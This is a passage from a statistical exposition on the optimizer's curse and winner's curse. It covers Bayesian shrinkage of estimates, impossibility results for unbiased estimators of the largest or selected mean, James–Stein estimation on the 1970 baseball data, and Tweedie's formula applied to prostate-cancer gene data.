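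An unbiased estimate equals the true value on average when the true value is fixed and the errors vary. A posterior mean is the average of the possible true values given the estimates. The chooser picks a project using the estimates, without knowing the true values, so the chosen project's posterior mean is still correct on average, while its original estimate tends to be too high.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that choosing by posterior mean also leads to better choices. If k is the option with the highest posterior mean M and j is the option with the highest raw estimate, then E[μ(k)] − E[μ(j)] = E[M(k) − M(j)], which cannot be negative because M(k) is never less than M(j).

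The guarantee holds on average over many decisions whose true values follow the prior, but not necessarily for any particular set of options. In the three-option example, suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that λ is ½. If the options are equally good, the corrected top estimate still averages 0.42 too high. At Δ = 1 it averages 0.07 too low, and at Δ = 2 it averages 0.81 too low. The average error is zero over all the sets of three that this prior would generate.

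### When the ranking changes

A company is evaluating three projects, and the prior for each project's value has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $5 million. In the first case, all the estimates are equally precise. In the second, the company knows project A well and project C hardly at all.

| Project | Estimate | Error s.d., equal case | Posterior mean | Error s.d., unequal case | Posterior mean |
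|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 5 | 12.0 | 2.5 | 13.2 |
| B | 16 | 5 | 13.0 | 5 | 13.0 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 15.0 | 10 | 12.0 |

When the estimates are equally precise and the projects share a prior, the correction shrinks the gaps between the estimates but keeps their order. The company still picks C but expects less from it. In the example with unequal precision, the order reverses, and the project with the lowest estimate becomes the best choice.

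In a July 2026 post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that the curse is that the naive estimate is too optimistic, not that the optimizer makes bad decisions. That holds in the equal case but not the unequal one. In 2007, Gelman had worked with Rogard and Lu on a different problem, a decision tree with many choices between two options. He calls Smith and Winkler's paper better than the 2007 one, partly because it makes a stronger case that the problem matters.

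Estimates normally differ in precision when one of the options is to carry on as before. Rasmusen considers a firm whose present policy is worth exactly 100, while new policies are worth 90 on average with a standard deviation of 15. If the errors in the staff's estimates also have a standard deviation of 15, the firm should adopt a new policy only if its estimate is above 110. An outsider may call the managers timid for rejecting a policy estimated at 108, but its posterior mean is only 99. If the standard deviation of the errors is 40, the threshold rises to 171.

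A reader of Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) made up a similar case with boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. Each of nine others has a label equal to its number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. The reader recommended the box marked 50, and was right, because each of the other nine held 45 coins. Someone who didn't know that could have made the same choice from the labels. The nine noisy labels have a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so λ is only about 0.07 and the 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the exact 50. This method learns the prior from the data, and it becomes far more reliable with thousands of parallel estimates.

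### What a wrong prior does

The proof assumes the prior is correct. A flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, makes λ equal to 1 and leaves the raw estimates unchanged. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people usually assume too wide a prior, because they know less than someone with the true prior would, so some of the curse remains.

How much remains is easy to calculate when the estimates are equally precise. Suppose that the company uses a weight λ′ and a prior mean m′ where the correct ones are λ and m. With g as the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the remaining disappointment is

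(λ′ − λ)·g·√(s² + σ²) + (1 − λ′)(m′ − m).

Suppose there are three options, the true values and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1 (s = σ = 1), and the prior mean is correct. If we choose the option with the highest raw estimate, its true value falls short of that estimate by 0.60 on average. Someone who thinks that s is 2 gives the estimates a weight of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5, which reduces the average shortfall to 0.36. Someone who thinks that s is ½ gives them a weight of 0.2, and the chosen option turns out better than the corrected estimate by 0.36 on average. An error in the prior mean matters more when the estimates are noisy, because the correction then gives the prior mean more weight.

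In these cases a wrong prior makes only the forecast wrong, but when the estimates differ in precision it can also lead to the wrong choice. If the true values of projects like A, B and C have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5, the posterior means in the unequal case become 13.9, 15.6 and 18.0, and C is the best project. The company would then lose money by applying the correction in the table. Smith and Winkler's partial remedy is a hierarchical prior, which treats the prior mean as uncertain too. It shrinks each estimate towards a mixture of the original prior mean and the average of the estimates.

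The shape of the prior matters as well. Rasmusen shows that the posterior mean need not lie between the prior mean and the estimate if the prior is skewed or has two peaks. Even a simple uniform prior behaves differently from a normal one. If new policies are worth anything from 93 to 103 with equal probability and errors never exceed 2, an estimate of 100 needs no correction, because the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 98 and 102. An estimate of 104, however, must be at least 1 too high. If errors can reach 10, an estimate of 100 reveals nothing, and the posterior mean is 98, the same as the prior mean. (Rasmusen gives 96.5, which mistakenly allows true values down to 90.)

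### Estimates that are already Bayesian

The corrected estimates don't need correcting again if they are posterior means based on a correct prior and all the available evidence. In that case, a second correction would make them too low. Some of Muehlhauser's readers had wondered whether the new estimates would need the same correction, since they are estimates too.

The requirement to condition on all the evidence is easy to miss. Suppose that two wells tap the same reservoir and have the same unknown value, with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each well has one estimate, with an independent error of standard deviation 1. An analyst who looks at each well separately halves its estimate, which gives the correct posterior mean for that estimate alone. The higher of the two results is still 0.28 too high on average, because the analyst has ignored the lower estimate when valuing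 the well with the higher one. The posterior mean given both estimates is a third of their sum for either well, and the expected disappointment is then zero.

One of Gelman's readers had long been puzzled because the curse seemed to contradict the rule of averages on which the proof relies. The puzzle goes away once we distinguish between expected payoffs estimated from a sample and true expectations given what the chooser knows. A figure labelled "expected value" in a report may be either.

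### Charities and the search for a prior

A sharp dispute about priors concerns charities. In 2010 Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, defended a charity that treats children for parasitic worms. A standard source put the cost of treatment at $3.40 per year of healthy life. Crouch argued that even if the charity wasted everything it did not spend directly on treatment, the cost would rise only to $4.60. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011) that allowing for waste does not make the $3.40 estimate any more reliable.

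Karnofsky's example of a proper adjustment is the one used by BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. It gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three real reviews of 5 stars therefore scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. But the site doesn't explain why it uses ten imaginary reviews instead of one or a hundred, and Karnofsky recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. Adjusting estimates for charities is even harder, because it is unclear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charitable spending in general, and nobody knows the average for any of these groups.

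David Barry, a reader, showed how much a typical charity's cost per life saved depends on how widely costs vary among charities. Suppose that an estimate of $100 per life saved is at the edge of the best 5 percent, and that the logarithms of charities' costs follow a normal distribution. If the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost by a factor of ten, a typical charity saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of ten thousand, a typical charity saves a life for $4,500.

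A normal prior can also make an action less attractive as the claims for it grow. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The posterior mean is X/(X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1, so a claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Karnofsky welcomes this as a defence against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money by threatening implausibly vast harm. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, agreed with adjusting estimates but objected that a normal or log-normal prior is wrong for such cases. His objection has force because the formula assumes that enormous effects are almost impossible, which is the point in dispute.

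Karnofsky doubts that anyone can do the calculation reasonably for charities and prefers to adjust by intuition. Muehlhauser calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst and not the Smith of Smith and Winkler, criticized both in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). A wrong-way reduction, a term Smith takes from David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has, in this case a record of past estimates alongside measured results. Smith's own guess at the chance of a technology such as whole-brain emulation (copying a brain into a computer) wavered between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 before settling on 1 in 1,000. Smith argues that such a number is no basis for a prior. Smith adds that a formal calculation is possible if Karnofsky really has a prior in mind, and that otherwise the adjustment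 is ordinary good judgment and should not be called Bayesian.

Smith is right that a calculation based on a guessed prior can look far more exact than it is. But leaving an estimate uncorrected doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives the same answer as a flat prior, and hardly anyone believes that a charity is as likely to be a million times better than average as twice as good. Smith recommends consulting several models and funding work whose results can be measured soon, rather than taking estimates at face value. Consulting several models fits the Bayesian formula well. If four independent studies of project C average 20, the standard deviation of the error falls from 10 to 5, and C's posterior mean rises from 12 to 15, the highest of the three. The studies must be independent, because four that share a mistaken assumption would not justify the same confidence.

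In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, Adam Salisbury writes that GiveWell's researchers mostly deal with the curse by adjusting the key inputs to their models sceptically, though not always consistently. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues for measuring the uncertainty in every input, which would allow an explicit correction of the final figure. If a model multiplies independent inputs and each one is already a correct posterior mean, the product is one too and needs no further correction, but taking even one input at face value brings the curse back.

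### Choosing without a prior

Ben-Haim also asks where the probability distributions would come from, and proposes a rule that doesn't need them. The decision maker first sets the lowest acceptable value, r. An option with estimated value V and a rough error scale w has robustness (V − r)/w, which is how much too high the estimate could be, in units of w, before the option's true value fell below r. The decision maker then picks the most robust option. Ben-Haim calls this robust-satisficing because the aim is a good enough result under the widest range of errors.

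If w is the standard deviation of each project's error, a requirement of 10 gives the three projects with unequal precision a robustness of 1.6 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.0 for C. The rule picks A, as the Bayesian correction did. If the requirement is 13, the figures are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the rule picks C. All three are equally robust at a requirement of 12. A company following the rule therefore takes the project with the most precise estimate if it needs only a modest return, but the one with the least precise estimate if it needs more than 12.

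Ben-Haim proves that under certain conditions the most robust option is also the one most likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody knows the exact probabilities. One sufficient condition is that each true value has a normal distribution centred on its estimate, with a spread proportional to w. But a flat prior would imply that distribution, and it leaves out the shrinkage that corrects the curse. If the prior in the table is right, the chance of being worth at least 13 is 54 percent for A and 41 percent for C, the robust choice.

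## Two normal populations and the missing unbiased estimator

Blumenthal and Cohen (1968), in *Estimation of the Larger of the Two Normal Means*, showed that no unbiased estimator of the larger mean exists for two normal populations with a known common variance. A decision maker with no prior therefore cannot use the two raw estimates and their standard error to calculate an estimate of the better option's value that is unbiased whatever the true values are. Dhariyal, Sharma and Krishnamoorthy extended the result in 1985 to any number of populations and, as van Hasselt reports, to a wider class of distributions that includes the exponential family.

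### Why no formula works

Hirano and Porter (2009), in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals*, give a short proof that also covers correlated estimates. Take two options with true values μ₁ and μ₂, and let T be any estimator at all, calculated from the estimates V₁ and V₂. If the errors are independent, its expectation is

E[T] = ∬ T(v₁, v₂) f(v₁ − μ₁) f(v₂ − μ₂) dv₁ dv₂,

where f is the normal curve of the errors. T can be as jagged as you like. It can jump, or follow a rule such as "average the two if they are close". But the true values enter the integral only through f, which is smooth. A small change in μ₁ slides one bell curve slightly to the side, so E[T] has a slope with respect to μ₁ everywhere, and that slope never jumps.

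If μ₂ stays at 10 while μ₁ rises from 8 to 12, the larger of the two stays at 10 until μ₁ reaches 10 and then rises one for one with μ₁, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. If T were unbiased, E[T] would equal the larger mean for every pair of true values, and its slope would have to make the same jump. It can't, because E[T] is a smooth function of μ₁. Adding a random element to T doesn't help, because the average over that element is also smooth.

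The kink is at a single point, but the bias is not confined to it. With normal errors, E[T] is analytic, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. Suppose T were unbiased for every pair of means in some small region where μ₁ is the larger. Then E[T] would equal μ₁ everywhere, so T would have to be V₁, which is biased whenever the second option is better. An estimator that uses both estimates symmetrically can therefore be unbiased at isolated gaps between the means, but not over a range of gaps.

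### Why more data does not settle it

For any fixed gap between the options, enough data makes the bias negligible. Suppose a single plot has an error of standard deviation 1 and the true gap between two wheat varieties is 0.1. With 100 plots per variety, the standard error of each average is also 0.1, and the higher average overstates the best true yield by 0.020 on average. With 10,000 plots per variety, the standard error is 0.01, so the gap is ten standard errors wide and the bias is practically zero. But if the gap is 0.01, the bias with 10,000 plots is 0.0020, which is again a fifth of the standard error, because the gap is again one standard error wide.

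Hirano and Porter make this precise by letting the gap shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of measurements n grows. Even if the original data aren't normal, any estimator of the larger mean then behaves, in the limit, like some estimator based on a single normal measurement of each option. The kink argument applies to those estimators, so no estimator is unbiased in this local sense, however large the sample.

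This affects confidence intervals as well. With ten equally good options and independent normal errors, the usual 95 percent interval around the highest average contains the true value only 78 percent of the time. More data makes the interval narrower but doesn't change how often it contains the true value.

### Subtracting an estimated bias

The simplest correction subtracts a constant from the highest estimate. The bias is never negative and is largest when all the options are equal. Dudewicz (1969) showed in *Estimation of Ordered Parameters* that subtracting half of that largest value minimizes the largest remaining bias, positive or negative, among constant corrections. For two options, this means subtracting 0.28σ, which leaves a bias of +0.28σ when the options are equal and almost −0.28σ when the gap between them is wide.

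A plug-in correction puts the observed gap between the estimates into the two-option bias formula and subtracts the result from the higher estimate. The next table gives the average effect at each true gap, in units of σ.

| True gap | Bias of highest estimate | Average amount subtracted | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.23 | +0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +0.13 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
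| 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

When the true means are equal, the correction removes only 41 percent of the bias, because the estimates are still 1.13σ apart on average. When the true means are 2σ apart, it subtracts more than twice what it should, because the estimates sometimes fall close together and the formula then gives a large correction.

The bootstrap, a family of methods that estimate bias by simulation, gives the same answer here. It treats the two estimates as the true values, adds fresh noise many times, and records how far the higher simulated value exceeds the higher original estimate on average. This average excess is the plug-in correction. Its expected value is the extra bias from adding a second round of noise to the first. When the two true values are equal, the bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. Two rounds of noise have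 a standard deviation only √2 times that of one, so the second round adds 0.23σ of bias, compared with 0.56σ from the first.

Bootstrapping the corrected estimate removes some of the remaining bias. When the two population means are equal, the bias falls from 0.56σ to 0.33σ after one correction, 0.28σ after two and 0.25σ after three.

### What it costs to get close to zero

Although exact unbiasedness is impossible, the bias can be made negligible, but only by accepting a very large variance. Doss and Sethuraman (1989), in *The Price of Bias Reduction when there is no Unbiased Estimate*, proved that if a quantity has no unbiased estimator, any sequence of estimators whose biases tend to zero must have variances that tend to infinity. Hirano and Porter point out that this happens at every pair of true values, including pairs so far apart that the highest estimate needed no correction.

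Suppose that, with normal errors, a sequence of estimators had biases going to zero while their variances stayed bounded. Because of the bound, some subsequence would converge weakly to a limiting estimator, meaning that its expectations would converge to that estimator's. The limiting estimator's expectation would then equal the larger mean at every pair of true values, making it unbiased. No unbiased estimator exists, so the variances cannot stay bounded.

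An explicit sequence shows how steep the price is. The larger mean equals the midpoint of the two means plus half the absolute gap, |d|/2. The average of V₁ and V₂ is an unbiased estimate of the midpoint, so all the difficulty is in |d|, which can be built up from waves:

|d| = (2/π) ∫₀^∞ (1 − cos td)/t² dt.

Each wave cos td has an unbiased estimate, cos tD × exp(t²τ²/2), where D is the observed difference, with standard deviation τ = σ√2. Noise shrinks the average of cos tD by a factor of exp(−t²τ²/2), and the multiplier exp(t²τ²/2) reverses this. Slow waves are enough to reproduce |d| away from its kink at d = 0. Reproducing the kink more sharply requires faster waves, whose multipliers grow rapidly, from 1.6 at t = 1/τ to about 270,000 at t = 5/τ. Dropping all the waves faster than t = L/τ gives an estimator of the larger mean with the following properties, in units of σ.

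| L | Largest bias at any gap | Standard deviation at a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 770 |

The higher estimate has its largest bias, 0.56, when the two population means are equal, and its standard deviation there is 0.83. The first reductions in bias therefore add little or nothing to the standard deviation, but cutting the bias from 0.11 to 0.09 multiplies the standard deviation by more than forty.

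A single bootstrap correction adds relatively little variance, raising the standard deviation at a tie from 0.83σ to 0.91σ. But by Doss and Sethuraman's theorem, repeating the correction to remove the remaining bias makes the variance grow without bound as the bias approaches zero. Hirano and Porter note that their result also covers corrections in several stages and corrections based on resampling. Van Hasselt notes that a bootstrap method Tibshirani and Tibshirani proposed in 2009 for choosing between classifiers still leaves the estimate biased, and usually makes it more variable.

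The problem also arises in auction research. Haile and Tamer (2003) estimated an upper limit on the distribution of what bidders were willing to pay by taking the lowest of several estimated curves. Such a minimum is too low on average, and they found that the bias can be severe in samples of realistic size. They reduced it with a correction, but no correction could have removed it completely.

### The largest mean and the selected mean

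Someone who has already picked an option usually wants to know the value of that option rather than the value of the best one. The largest mean, max μ, is a fixed number, while the selected mean, μ(c), is the true value of whichever option had the highest estimate and so depends on the data.

Suppose that two estimates are 10 and 9, with σ = 1 and a flat prior. The expected true value of the option at 10 is then 10, but the expected value of the larger of the two true values is 10.20, because the option at 9 might be the better one. Blumenthal and Cohen included this kind of posterior expectation among the five estimators they compared. When the two true values are equal, its bias is 0.80σ, against 0.56σ for the highest estimate. In that case, a Bayesian calculation that seems correct for the largest mean overestimates the selected option's true value by more, on average, than the highest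 estimate does.

Cohen and Sackrowitz (1989), in *Two stage conditionally unbiased estimators of the selected mean*, call an estimator of the selected mean unbiased if its expectation equals the expected selected mean. With two options, the expected selected mean is μ₂ + dΦ(d/τ), where d is now μ₁ − μ₂ and may be negative. This is a smooth function of the true values, so Hirano and Porter's proof, which requires a kink, doesn't rule out an unbiased estimator.

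No unbiased estimator exists for the mean of whichever of two normal populations has the higher sample mean. *Estimation after selection from bivariate normal population using LINEX loss function* (2019) credits this result to Putter and Rubinstein (1968). Jeyaratnam and Panchapakesan (1983), in *An Estimation Problem Relating to Subset Selection for Normal Populations*, prove a version for estimators with finite variance, where the two populations have a known common variance and the data come from a single round.

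The highest estimate exceeds the selected mean by τφ(d/τ) on average. To remove this bias, we would need to subtract a function g(D) of the observed difference whose average is τφ(d/τ) at every true gap d. As a function of d, that average is a bell curve of width τ. But averaging g over the noise in D already spreads it out by a width of τ, so g itself must have no width. No ordinary function meets this requirement, because g would have to be zero unless the two estimates tie exactly, and infinite if they do.

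An approximation subtracts σ²/ε from the higher estimate when the two estimates are within ε of each other, and nothing otherwise. With ε = 0.1σ, this removes nearly all the disappointment, whatever the gap between the true means. But when the options are equal, it subtracts 10σ in about 6 percent of cases, which triples the standard deviation of the winner's estimate to 2.6σ. With ε = 0.01σ, it subtracts 100σ and the standard deviation rises to 7.6σ.

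Jeyaratnam and Panchapakesan give a different proof that no unbiased estimator exists. They add a noisy, independent measurement of the gap. With this extra measurement, an unbiased estimator does exist, and exactly one has the smallest possible variance. That variance grows without limit as the extra measurement gets noisier. But an unbiased estimator that did not use the extra measurement would have a fixed variance, which the smallest variance could never exceed, so no such estimator can exist. Cohen and Sackrowitz's two-stage unbiased estimators also depend on fresh data.

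Plug-in corrections for the selected mean err in the same pattern as those for the largest mean. Subtracting τφ(D/τ) leaves a bias of +0.17σ when the true means are equal, +0.09σ when they differ by σ, and −0.07σ when they differ by 3σ. Multiplying the correction by √2 removes the bias when the means are equal but overcorrects at every other gap.

A similar limit applies to selection by a threshold. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves that no estimator of a normal mean is unbiased among the results that pass a significance test.

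### What remains possible

These theorems rule out an estimator that is unbiased at every gap, but a biased estimate can still be accurate. When the highest estimate is used to estimate the larger mean, its mean squared error is σ² − d·b(d), where b(d) is the maximization bias at a gap of d. This error never exceeds σ², the mean squared error of a single unbiased measurement of the option known to be best. At a gap of 2σ it is 0.90σ², and the plug-in correction raises it to 1.07σ². At a tie, the correction lowers it from σ² to 0.94σ².

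Ignoring the ranking can be better still when the options are close. The plain average of the two estimates has a mean squared error of σ²/2 + d²/4. This is half the error of the highest estimate when the options are tied, and it stays lower until the gap reaches about 1.1σ. Blumenthal and Cohen's hybrid estimators therefore use the average when the estimates are close together and the highest estimate when they are far apart. Fuentes and Gopal (2017), in *A Constrained Conditional Likelihood Approach for Estimating the Means of Selected Populations*, reach a similar rule for any number of populations, without a prior. No such rule is best at every gap. Jeyaratnam and Panchapakesan compared three families of estimators for a procedure that keeps both options when their estimates are close, and the best family depended on the gap.

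A median-unbiased estimate, as Birnbaum (1964) defines it in *Median-Unbiased Estimators*, is as likely to be too high as too low, but it need not be right on average. Hirano and Porter (2012), in *Impossibility results for nondifferentiable functionals*, show that no estimator of the largest mean has even this property in large samples when the gap between the means is comparable to the standard error. A one-sided guarantee is still easy to get. With two options, subtracting 0.55σ from the higher estimate gives a figure that is at or below the larger mean at least half the time, whatever the gap. When one option is far ahead, the figure is too low about 71 percent of the time.

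The selected mean has an exactly median-unbiased estimator. Given the runner-up's estimate, the winner's estimate comes from a normal curve cut off at that point, and the estimator is the true mean that would make the winner's observed estimate the median of the cut-off curve. This lowers the winner's estimate by only 0.03σ if the two estimates are 2σ apart, and by 0.31σ if they are σ apart. But if they are 0.1σ apart, it lowers the winner's estimate by 6.8σ, far below the runner-up's. Confidence intervals built on the same idea have the same weakness. Andrews and colleagues developed an exact interval of this kind in 2024, and *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) describes its expected width as unreasonably large.

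Posterior means don't contradict any of these theorems, since their errors cancel only on average over the prior and not at every gap.

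## Thousands of genes at once: empirical Bayes and Tweedie's formula

A posterior mean removes the expected disappointment only if the prior is right, and a company with three projects mostly has to guess its prior. Researchers who measure thousands of genes in one experiment can learn the prior from the estimates, as the reader with the boxes of gold coins could do from only nine labels. The statistician Herbert Robbins developed such methods in the 1950s and called them empirical Bayes.

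### Eighteen baseball players

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris tested the idea on the 1970 baseball season. Albert (2024) recounts in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* that they wanted one extreme performer and chose Roberto Clemente, who had 18 hits in his first 45 at-bats (attempts), a batting average of 0.400. They searched the New York Times sports pages for 17 other players with exactly 45 at-bats, so that all 18 averages would be about equally noisy. They set out to predict each player's average over the rest of the season.

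They used a method due to Charles Stein and his graduate student Willard James. For k estimates V(i) with mean V̄ and error variance σ², the James–Stein estimate is

V̄ + c·(V(i) − V̄), where c = 1 − (k − 3)σ² / Σ(V(j) − V̄)².

The fraction c estimates λ, the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences. If the true values have variance s², the sum of squares averages (k − 1)(s² + σ²). Dividing σ² by this sum and multiplying by a constant therefore estimates the noise share, 1 − λ. The constant is k − 3 rather than k − 1 because the average of a reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of the average.

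For the 18 players, V̄ is 0.265, σ² is 0.265 × 0.735/45 = 0.0043, and the sum of squares is 0.082, so c is 0.21. Every average moves almost four fifths of the way to 0.265. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) lists the results for nine of the players.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
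| F. Howard | 0.356 | 0.285 | 0.276 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.280 | 0.222 |
| Petrocelli | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.264 |
| E. Rodriguez | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.226 |
| Campaneris | 0.200 | 0.252 | 0.286 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.242 | 0.200 |

Over all 18 players, the squared errors add up to 0.077 for the early averages and 0.022 for the James–Stein estimates. The top four players averaged 0.367 early on and 0.286 afterwards. Their James–Stein estimates average 0.287, so the correction is almost exact for the group. It barely reduces the size of the error for Clemente alone, since his early average was 0.054 too high and his James–Stein estimate is 0.052 too low.

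James and Stein proved, without using a prior, that with four or more options and normal errors of equal size, their estimates have a smaller expected total squared error than the raw ones, whatever the true values are. Statisticians call the result Stein's paradox because Clemente's hits raise the estimate for Thurman Munson, although neither man's batting affects the other's. The theorem would hold even for 18 unrelated quantities, but the raw estimates would usually be so far apart that c would be close to 1 and the estimates would hardly change. The theorem also concerns only the total error, so it doesn't guarantee a better estimate for the player at the top.

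Morris later asked whether Ty Cobb, who batted above 0.400 in 1911, 1912 and 1922, was ever truly a 0.400 hitter. Albert calculated a probability of 0.76 that he was in at least one season. This probability concerns Cobb's highest true ability in any season, not his ability in 1911, when his average was highest.

### Tweedie's formula

James–Stein estimation moves every estimate the same fraction of the way to the mean. This suits true values that follow a normal distribution, but most genes have little to do with any given disease and a few may have a lot. In 1956 Robbins published a formula, which he credited to M. K. Tweedie, that works for any distribution of true values.

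Let z be an estimate with a normal error of known standard deviation σ. Let g be the unknown density of the true values, and let h be the normal curve of the errors. The density of the estimates, f, is what results from adding the noise to the true values:

f(z) = ∫ h(z − μ) g(μ) dμ.

The slope of a normal curve is the curve itself times the distance from its centre, divided by −σ². Differentiating f therefore gives

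f′(z) = ∫ [(μ − z)/σ²] h(z − μ) g(μ) dμ.

Now divide both sides by f(z). By Bayes' rule, h(z − μ)g(μ)/f(z) is the posterior density of μ given z, so the integral becomes a posterior average:

f′(z)/f(z) = (E[μ | z] − z)/σ².

The left-hand side is the slope of ln f(z). Solving for the posterior mean gives Tweedie's formula:

E[μ | z] = z + σ² · (slope of ln f at z).

The answer depends on the prior g only through f, and every estimate in the experiment is a draw from f. With thousands of draws, a histogram shows the shape of f directly. Recovering g itself would be much harder, because it would mean undoing the blur added by the noise.

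In the upper tail f falls as z rises, so more options have estimates slightly below z than slightly above it. More of the options at z were therefore raised by error than lowered by it, so the formula subtracts from z.

If the true values are normal with mean m and variance s², then f is normal with the same mean and variance s² + σ². The slope of ln f is −(z − m)/(s² + σ²), and the formula becomes

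z − (z − m)·σ²/(s² + σ²) = (1 − λ)m + λz,

the linear shrinkage used for the three projects. Other priors give other corrections. If the density of the true values falls off like e^(−μ), then far out in the tail f falls off like e^(−z), the slope of ln f is −1, and the formula subtracts σ² from every high estimate, however high it is.

Differentiating Tweedie's formula with respect to z shows that the posterior mean rises with z at a rate equal to the posterior variance divided by σ². A variance cannot be negative, so equally precise estimates keep their order under any shared prior, not just a normal one.

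### The prostate data

Efron applied the formula to a study of 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy controls, which measured the activity of 6,033 genes in each man. For every gene he computed a z-value, the difference between the two groups on a scale where the error has a standard deviation of 1. If no gene's activity differed between the groups, about 8 z-values would exceed 3, but 49 did.

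To estimate f, Efron grouped the z-values into narrow bins and fitted a smooth curve with seven adjustable parameters to the resulting histogram. The curve was a natural spline, which is made of cubic pieces that join smoothly and becomes straight at both ends. The corrected values are close to zero for z-values between −2 and 2. Those for the ten most extreme genes are listed below.

| Gene | z-value | Corrected | Reduction in size | Rank among the ten after correction |
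|---|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | 5.29 | 4.11 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 1720 | 4.83 | 3.65 | 1.18 | 2 |
| 332 | 4.47 | 3.24 | 1.23 | 7 |
| 364 | −4.42 | −3.57 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 914 | 4.40 | 3.16 | 1.24 | 8 |
| 3940 | −4.33 | −3.52 | 0.81 | 4 |
| 4546 | −4.29 | −3.47 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 1068 | 4.25 | 2.99 | 1.26 | 9 |
| 579 | 4.19 | 2.92 | 1.27 | 10 |
| 4331 | −4.14 | −3.30 | 0.84 | 6 |

The correction changes the order when genes are ranked by the size of the difference, regardless of sign. The lower tail of the fitted curve falls more gently than the upper one, so the formula shrinks negative z-values less than positive ones. Gene 4331, which has a negative z-value, moves from tenth place to sixth, ahead of four genes whose z-values are larger in absolute value.

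The correction also matters for follow-up studies, because the number of subjects needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Using the corrected value instead of the raw one increases the number of men needed by about two thirds for gene 610 and about doubles it for gene 579.

A normal prior would have been a serious mistake here. James–Stein estimation multiplies every z-value in these data by roughly 0.22, which would reduce gene 610 to 1.2. A reanalysis, *An Empirical Bayes Optimal Discovery Procedure Based on Semiparametric Hierarchical Mixture Models*, estimated that 72 percent of the genes had no difference and found a skewed prior with several peaks for the rest. Because so many genes have no difference, the overall spread is small, and a normal prior with that spread gives large effects almost no probability.

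The number of genes tested does not appear in the formula. If none of the 6,033 genes differed between the groups, the highest z-value would still average about 3.7, entirely from error. Subtracting 3.7 from gene 610's z-value would leave 1.6, far below the formula's estimate of 4.11. That subtraction is too large because the 49 genes with z-values above 3 show that many real differences exist. *False discovery rates* makes the general point that the results of the tests matter, not their number.

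### How well the data fix the tail

The winners lie where the histogram has the fewest observations. Only six of the 6,033 genes have z-values above 4.14. If ln f is a straight line there, the 95 percent confidence interval for its slope, based on those six genes alone, runs from −0.85 to −4.5. The corrected value for gene 610 could then be anything from 4.4 down to 0.8.

Efron's curve gives a single figure because it is smooth, so genes with less extreme z-values influence its slope at the end. But ln f is curved above z = 3. A fit that uses a fourth-degree polynomial for ln f has a slope of −1.54 at z = 3.5 and −1.26 at z = 5.29. If ln f were straight there, the 49 genes in that range would determine its slope to within about 14 percent. Using more of the data makes the estimated slope less variable but brings in genes where the true slope is different.

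That polynomial corrects gene 610 to 4.03, close to the spline's 4.11, which suggests that the choice of curve matters little here. But both curves use the same six genes in the tail, so their agreement is little evidence of how much the answer would change with another 102 men. Simulations are better evidence of that. In 100 simulated experiments, each with 1,000 estimates whose true values followed an exponential distribution, the 20 highest estimates were about σ too high on average. After correction with a five-parameter spline, the errors centred on zero and were no more spread out than before. An exponential prior is a favourable case, however, because ln f does become straight in its tail.

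A freely fitted f can also be one that no prior could produce. If ln f bends downwards too sharply, the implied posterior variance is negative. In *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, Efron works with an alternative called g-modeling, which fits a flexible curve to the prior g and computes f from it. Any prior fitted this way gives a proper posterior, but the method assumes more about the shape of g.

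### Genome studies

Genome-wide association studies test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for a link with a disease or trait. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* contrasts Tweedie's formula with corrections that treat each variant separately. A conditional-likelihood correction accounts for a variant having passed the significance threshold but ignores all the other variants. The empirical Bayes method of Ferguson and colleagues, which uses Tweedie's formula, counts the z-values in bins of equal width, fits a smooth curve to the counts and uses the curve's slope to correct each estimate, so every variant contributes to the correction of every other.

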